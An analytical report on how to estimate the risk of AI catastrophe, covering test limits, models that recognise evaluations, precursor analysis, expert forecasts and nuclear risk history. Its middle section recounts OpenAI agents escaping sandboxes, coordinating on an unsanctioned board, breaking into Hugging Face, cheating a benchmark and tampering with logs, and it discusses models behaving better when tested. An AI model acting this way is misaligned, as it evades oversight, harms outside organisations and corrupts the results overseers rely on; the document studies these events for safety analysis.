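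The AI systems available for testing are also weaker than those that might cause a catastrophe. Reed, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, notes that all the evidence for AI companies' safety plans comes from models that remain subhuman in important respects. In a similar case, Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If one method has kept five generations of AI under control, that observer should put the chance that it fails on the sixth at one in seven. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth generation resembles the first five, and that assumption would not hold for the first model to surpass its overseers.

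Finally, test conditions differ from the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another. A superintelligence in use might have a real opportunity to take control, which no responsible tester would give it.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an aircraft's software, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They asked 12 models to judge the origin of 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89,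 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

The exact figures depend on the method. Using a fixed set of questions, rather than questions chosen for each model, could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Records of real use also looked more or less test-like depending on which AI had written the replies. Li and colleagues adjusted for both, so the general pattern is more reliable than the ranking of two models with similar scores.

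They measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, which leaves open whether models think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned unprompted about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models may recognise other tests without mentioning it. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness, how safely the models behaved changed, so awareness can affect test results.

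If a model recognised 80% of its tests as tests and always behaved well on those, it would pass them however it behaved in use. Only the other 600,000 of the three million clean tasks would then be informative, and the upper bound would rise to five in a million. If the model recognised every test, the results would give no upper bound. The testers would not know how many tests the model had recognised.

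### Forecasting failures from small samples

A test can show how close a model came to failing, as well as whether it failed. Jones and colleagues estimate this by calculating the probability that a given query would produce a harmful answer. They can ask the same query many times, or look up the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives that answer.

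They then use the ten most dangerous queries in the sample to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be. They convert each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, *p*, to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line and extend it. If the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, the line predicts about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

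In one study, 86% of forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This improves on waiting for failures, but the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in use and that attackers don't adapt. It also requires someone to specify the harmful answer, which is possible for a recipe for chlorine gas but much harder for the first step of a takeover that nobody has thought of.

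### Precursors

People can also learn from accidents that almost happened. A precursor is a lesser event that shares some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores such events at nuclear power plants. If a backup generator fails to start during a power cut, for instance, analysts mark the generator as failed in a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, leading to reactor core damage. If two safeguards remained, with independent failure chances of one in 100 and one in 50, the event would score one in 5,000. The Commission classes an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000.

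Precursors are far more common than accidents, so they provide data even when no accident has occurred. Twenty precursors a year with an average score of one in 10,000 imply about one accident every 500 years. But the scores come from the plant model, and simply counting precursors is a poor substitute for it. If 20 precursors pass without an accident, the chance that the next one will become an accident could still be as high as 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

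### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented precursor of an AI takeover so far, and other warning signs came before it. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another through a system that supplied software to their test environment. In early July, agents compromised that system and caused an outage. They later used another flaw in it to escape their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

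Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, including Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

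According to early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. The noze article also puts the number of agents in the attack at 700. The table extends Christiano and Wiblin's comparison between the attack and a takeover attempt.

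| Step of a takeover | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents coordinate without permission | Present: they shared a message board and divided up work for days |
| They escape confinement | Present: they got out of their sandboxes |
| They enter other organisations' computers | Present: they broke into Hugging Face |
| They hide what they are doing | Partly present: they tried to tamper with logs |
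| They treat people as obstacles to overcome | Absent |
| They seek lasting control over society | Absent |
| They defeat efforts to stop them | Absent: Hugging Face contained the attack |

A nuclear analyst would score the event by the chance that the missing steps would have followed. Suppose that agents in such an attack have a one in ten chance of turning against people and seeking lasting control and, if they do, a one in ten chance of defeating all resistance. The score is then one in 100, well above the Commission's threshold for a significant precursor. If each chance is one in 1,000, the score is one in a million, and the event barely counts as a precursor. Nobody has a model of AI takeover that could decide between these figures. Knowing where the attack stopped doesn't help either, because a single precursor that stops short is compatible with almost any score.

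Counting more incidents would help with the early steps. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. To calculate a rate, analysts would need to know how many tasks the models did and how many incidents went unnoticed. They would also need reliable records, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

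### What survivors can observe

Only survivors can study human history, which can lead them to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, shows how large this error can be for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Suppose asteroids strike 50 of 100 Earth-like planets, and intelligent observers later live on all 50 planets that escaped but on only five of those struck. Of the 55 planets with observers, five have an impact in their past, which is 9%, although the true rate is 50%. Observers who treated their own planet's history as a fair sample would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. In general, if the chance of an impact is *P* and the chance that observers exist after one is *Q*, the share of observers who find an impact in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). For any *P* below 1, this share falls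 towards zero as *Q* does.

Critics object that this ignores evidence, because survival is more likely if the danger is small. The philosopher John Leslie gave an example in a debate about why the universe permits life. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and she survives. She could not have observed her own death, but she should still conclude that the marksmen probably meant to miss. The same reasoning applies to a danger that begins during someone's lifetime. If the probability that it kills everyone is 10% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 0.5%. If the probability is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 95%. Survival then favours the lower figure by about 185 to one.

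The criticism is persuasive for dangers that people have lived through, including today's AI systems, though people have lived with those for only a few years. It offers no reassurance about superintelligence. None has existed yet, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence about whether one would be safe or deadly. Precursors are more informative because people survive them and can study them.

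### Whether the answers will come in time

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects several of the most fundamental debates about AI safety to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course, so he wants people to act without waiting. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a rough figure meant to convey that these debates are still open. Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation, and previously held that post at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

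His argument allows for warning signs. According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI system could kill everyone with just four skills: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He adds that companies deliberately train for very similar skills. The July attack involved hacking, coordination and some attempts at concealment. But he lacks evidence about how systems will behave once they surpass the people overseeing them, and tests on weaker systems cannot provide it directly. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that nobody may know when such systems will arrive until it is too late for an international response.

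Others think people can already learn a good deal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues from the trend that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. Incidents also change minds. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), published in The Intrinsic Perspective, describes how its writer grew more sceptical about AI after GPT-4, then reversed his view after a summer in which AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics and, by his count, committed at least 20 felonies.

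METR wants investigators to learn more from each incident. Its questions, as listed by The Decoder, include whether the agents deceived people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would address that cause. Some of these are relevant to debates that Irving considers open. For example, developers disagree about whether penalising a model for cheating makes it honest or teaches it to cheat more carefully. If experiments on several generations of models kept finding that the penalty made them honest, that should lower Irving's 50%, even though none of the models was superintelligent. He is therefore too pessimistic if he means that nothing important can be learned in time. His pessimism is better justified about the last steps of a takeover, because people who agree on every detail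 of the July attack can still disagree about whether a far more capable system would want power or could keep it.

Later incidents may also be harder to detect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If models get better at hiding what they do, reported incidents could fall while the danger grows. They would also fall if developers had made the models safer. Investigators would need logs that the agents could not alter to tell which had happened.

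## Expert forecasts of dates and of catastrophe

To estimate when very capable AI will arrive, or how likely it is to end in catastrophe, governments usually have to ask experts. A forecast date means little without a definition of "very capable AI". A probability of catastrophe also needs a time period and an assumption about what people will do during it, and many published figures lack at least one of these.

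### When very capable AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Its forecasts use three milestones. The first, an Automated Coder, arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

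The group's dates have moved a lot in both directions. In December 2025 it published a model that put the Automated Coder at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, says these dates were about four years later than before because the new model allowed for power shortages, delays in building data centres and a limited supply of chips. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. In November the group forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland as saying his median for this milestone had been about 2030.

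The main cause was a report by METR. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues take the report to imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4%, so the result is evidence against their model as well as of faster progress. They could not establish what was wrong with the model.

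They then tried several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run) or in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does. Most of the answers fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods draw heavily on one company's figures, including what its employees say about their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report.

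In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Naam compares the time horizons implied by benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own offices. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon in office use was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

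If both measures grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would delay superintelligence by only about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's office figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. If that continues, the November forecasts are much too early. Five months is a short period for judging a trend, though, and the AI Futures Project's critics and defenders both depend on what companies choose to release.

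Other forecasters use different milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an expert panel's median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Some questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, use definitions that are much easier to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite one about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the site's 96% forecast that AI would pass by 2040, but thought the result would mean little for policy.

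| Forecaster | When | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model | December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
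| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the Institute's general intelligence are similarly demanding standards, yet the forecasts for them are more than 20 years apart. The panel answered before METR's report came out, which may explain some of the difference. Forecasters disagree more deeply about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to then improve so fast that it can soon do the rest of white-collar work. Someone who thinks chips, experiments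 and messy real-world tasks will slow that improvement can accept an automated researcher in 2027 and still expect the rest to take decades.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Forecasts of catastrophe cover periods from a few years to a century, so comparing them requires some arithmetic. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is

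1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

An annual catastrophe risk of 0.5% adds up to about 22% over 50 years, while a risk of 0.05% adds up to about 2.5%. Two ministers who hold these views will disagree about how likely their grandchildren are to see a catastrophe, although both are almost sure that next year will pass without one.

Waiting does little to settle their dispute. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 95% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower rate a 51% probability after such a decade, and 56% after 50 years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 years without a catastrophe to reject the higher rate, 0.5% a year, with 95% confidence.

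The same formula converts estimates over different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A chance of exactly 10% over a decade is equivalent to slightly over 1% a year. At that rate, the risk over 50 years would be 41%.

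But a constant rate describes the risk from asteroids better than the risk from superintelligence. The risk of a superintelligence takeover is zero until superintelligence exists. It might be highest soon afterwards, then fall if people learn how to control such systems. Two forecasters who give the same probability of catastrophe by 2100 can therefore disagree about whether most of the danger comes in the 2030s or the 2080s, and a government would need to know which period is more dangerous.

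### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring experts' estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants: 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. On distant questions, including extinction, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

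The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter's estimates were too close to zero to see on the report's graph. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

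The Institute then held a smaller and more intensive discussion, which it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. After the two groups had read each other's arguments and debated for weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

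Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans by 2100, and disagreed mainly about what would follow. The sceptics expected change to come more slowly and thought that killing or permanently disempowering everyone would be very hard. They also wanted much stronger evidence before believing that something unprecedented was likely. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments that powerful systems would come into conflict with people. When the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

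The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would have closed only a small part of the gap.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Institute checked many of the tournament's near-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

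These four results are some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, although they largely overlap as evidence, since faster progress would have caused them all. They are a much weaker reason to trust the experts more about extinction. Someone could predict the Olympiad result exactly and still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would seek power. Across all resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

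Before these results were available, Narayanan and Kapoor advised readers who trusted the extinction estimates at all to prefer those of the superforecasters, because forecasting training had mattered more than subject knowledge in earlier research. The results weaken that advice for questions about future AI capabilities, but they don't show whose extinction estimates are more accurate.

### Individual estimates and their conditions

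Public estimates by well-known people run from a few per cent to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of "doom" at 99% or more. It notes that some people use the word to mean extinction, and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, gives a 10–20% chance of extinction, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure may cover outcomes that people survive, so he is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hinton.

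The people who give these numbers often express doubt about them. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes Irving on how he reached his rough figure of 50%. Several years ago he concluded that the risk was between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it further, and he later decided that the honest thing was to take the average.

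That average depends on the range and on which kind of mean one uses. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 90% is 50%, but the geometric mean is 30%, since 30 is three times 10 and 90 is three times 30. If Irving's range had started at 0.1%, the two means would have been about 45% and 3%. The arithmetic mean is right if he considers every value in the range equally likely, but he has no evidence that they are. His figure is best read as meaning that he cannot rule out either a low risk or a very high one. He doesn't expect his estimate to leave the 10% to 90% range before people either survive superintelligence or fail to.

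In lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano says that the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He does not expect them to do that, so he hopes the actual probability is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high under realistic policies. He also thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. In his view, a takeover would probably kill many people, but he does not equate it with extinction.

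Without a condition like Christiano's, an estimate can mislead its users. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without an international treaty and 2% with one, and the chance of a treaty at 80%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. If a minister reads only the 5.6%, decides that the danger is modest and abandons the treaty, the risk rises to 20% by her estimate. One reader made a similar point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid assuming that nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful.

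People who share arguments and colleagues can also share mistakes, so several similar estimates do not amount to several independent pieces of evidence. Mother Jones describes the people who fear extinction from AI as a small world, and notes that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, two of the most prominent to issue recent warnings, are married. The group may still be right.

### Multiplying the steps

An estimate is easier to criticise if the forecaster shows the reasoning behind it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

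| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do enormous damage | 65% |
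| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to each step can shift the result that much. Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, raises it to almost 13%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could choose confidently between 55% and 75% for the fourth step.

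Breaking a risk into steps can also bias the answer. A long list of steps tends to produce a low estimate, especially if the forecaster forgets that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, once AI has done enormous damage by seeking power, a complete loss of human control should look more likely than it does today. Carlsmith's list also covers only one route to catastrophe. A gradual loss of human influence, with no system seeking power, would not pass through its fourth step.

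Multiplying best guesses for each step can also mislead, because it ignores how uncertain each guess is. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed this for the question of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Multiplying a best guess for each factor suggests that there should be many civilisations. When they included the full range of uncertainty about each factor, they found a substantial chance that there are none, even though the average number remained high.

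The same thing happens with a simplified version of Carlsmith's calculation. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and for each one the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true probability is 10% or 90%. Her average for each step is 50%, so her overall probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. There are 16 equally likely combinations of the four:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
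|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81%, about an eighth of the 6.25% mean. The risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations, but it is 66% in one, which accounts for most of the mean. The forecaster can truthfully say both that the risk is probably below 1% and that the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%. If she had to bet once on whether the catastrophe would happen, she should use 6.25%, because the median ignores how high the risk is in the worst combination and so would understate the danger.

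This calculation assumes that errors in the steps are independent, which is doubtful. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to make AI safe may also overestimate how easily people could stop it. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that all four steps have a probability of 90% or that all four have a probability of 10%. The average for each step is still 50%, but the overall probability rises from 6.25% to 33%. An analyst who combines one expert's figure for the first step with another's for the second ignores any correlation between each expert's estimates, and may conclude too readily that the risk is probably low.

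### Whether these numbers can support policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify any probability it relies on.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, from a theory, or from her own judgement, backed by a record of success.
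3. No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. No reliable theory gives its probability.
5. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting events of this kind.
6. Governments therefore have no adequate basis for using these probabilities in policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the third premise is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, argues that a country leaving the euro would have looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to the class of failed negotiations. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these indicates whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, the main uncertainties.

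They support the fourth premise by contrasting AI with asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any they have seen will occur. AI has no comparable relation between small accidents and large ones. Forecasters would also have to allow for the chance that even a good model is wrong. Christiano effectively grants both premises, since he says he has neither a quantitative model nor a reference class. He still concludes that developers should probably slow down, so his case does not depend on anyone accepting his number.

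Narayanan and Kapoor support the fifth premise by comparing two hypothetical forecasters. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score. Ordinary forecasting contests would therefore fail to expose someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers.

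But this calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between their questions obscure the small difference in skill. About 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if those questions also covered only events with less than a 1% chance. A tournament of that size would be expensive but possible, so the exaggeration could in principle be detected. The premise still holds, however, because skill at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to an event that depends on how a superintelligence behaves.

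Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. The tournament's results on AI benchmarks show that forecasters can also guess too low, at least about what AI will be able to do.

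Forecasters also reply that officials who give up probabilities will still use words such as "unlikely" and "negligible", which people interpret differently and nobody can score. Numbers at least make disagreement visible. If sceptics and worriers also estimate the probability of some event before 2030, their predictions can be checked against what happens. This is a good reason to publish forecasts, but not enough to justify a law that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

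The argument also doesn't establish which policy is right. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, that doesn't justify an estimate of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and a reader replied by asking how they can be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. They place the burden of proof only on those who favor restriction. But a government that permits superintelligence also exposes people to a risk, and those people could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small.

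In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers is too uncertain to take a position on the probability, but he concludes that more people should think seriously about the question because so much is at stake. He adds that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against such reasoning because, when the loss is large enough, even an invented probability can justify almost any sacrifice. Nobody can show that mathematicians' work would cut the risk by 0.1% rather than a thousandth of that, or that it would not speed up dangerous research. Gowers's case for studying the problem is stronger than his arithmetic, since study takes few resources compared with banning superintelligence or building it.

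Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader accepts this but asks that the policies also help if the risk is high.

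## How risk calculations fared for other technologies

People calculated the chance of disaster for several earlier technologies before any disaster happened. Some calculations relied on well-tested physics and others on little more than guesses. Later events have shown how accurate some of the estimates were.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, and the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, it would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run this risk (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

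Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos concluded that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in 1946 as report LA-602. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which hot air would lose it as radiation. Where they didn't know a quantity, they assumed a dangerous value. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

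The three physicists gave no probability, but Compton did in an interview published in 1959. He said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

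Later work supported Bethe. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that no nuclear explosion could spread through the Earth's air or oceans. Making the oceans burn would require about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb. The original argument succeeded because it rested on well-understood forces and left a margin even under pessimistic assumptions. But a year after the test, Konopinski and his co-authors admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for further work.

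### Reactors

Nuclear engineers could not show that a meltdown was impossible, so they estimated how often one would happen. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in a melted core. Rasmussen's team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

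In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group could not say whether the figures were too high or too low. One complaint was that the team could not properly quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safeguards. If two backup pumps each fail independently one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that also stops the other, such as a flood in their shared room, both fail about one time in 900. A common-cause failure occurred in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems.

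The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979, after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that traditional analysis had struggled to predict this combination of faulty equipment and human error, and that the new methods were well suited to it. The accident made regulators take Rasmussen's diagrams more seriously, even though the Commission had withdrawn its support for the study's summary two months earlier.

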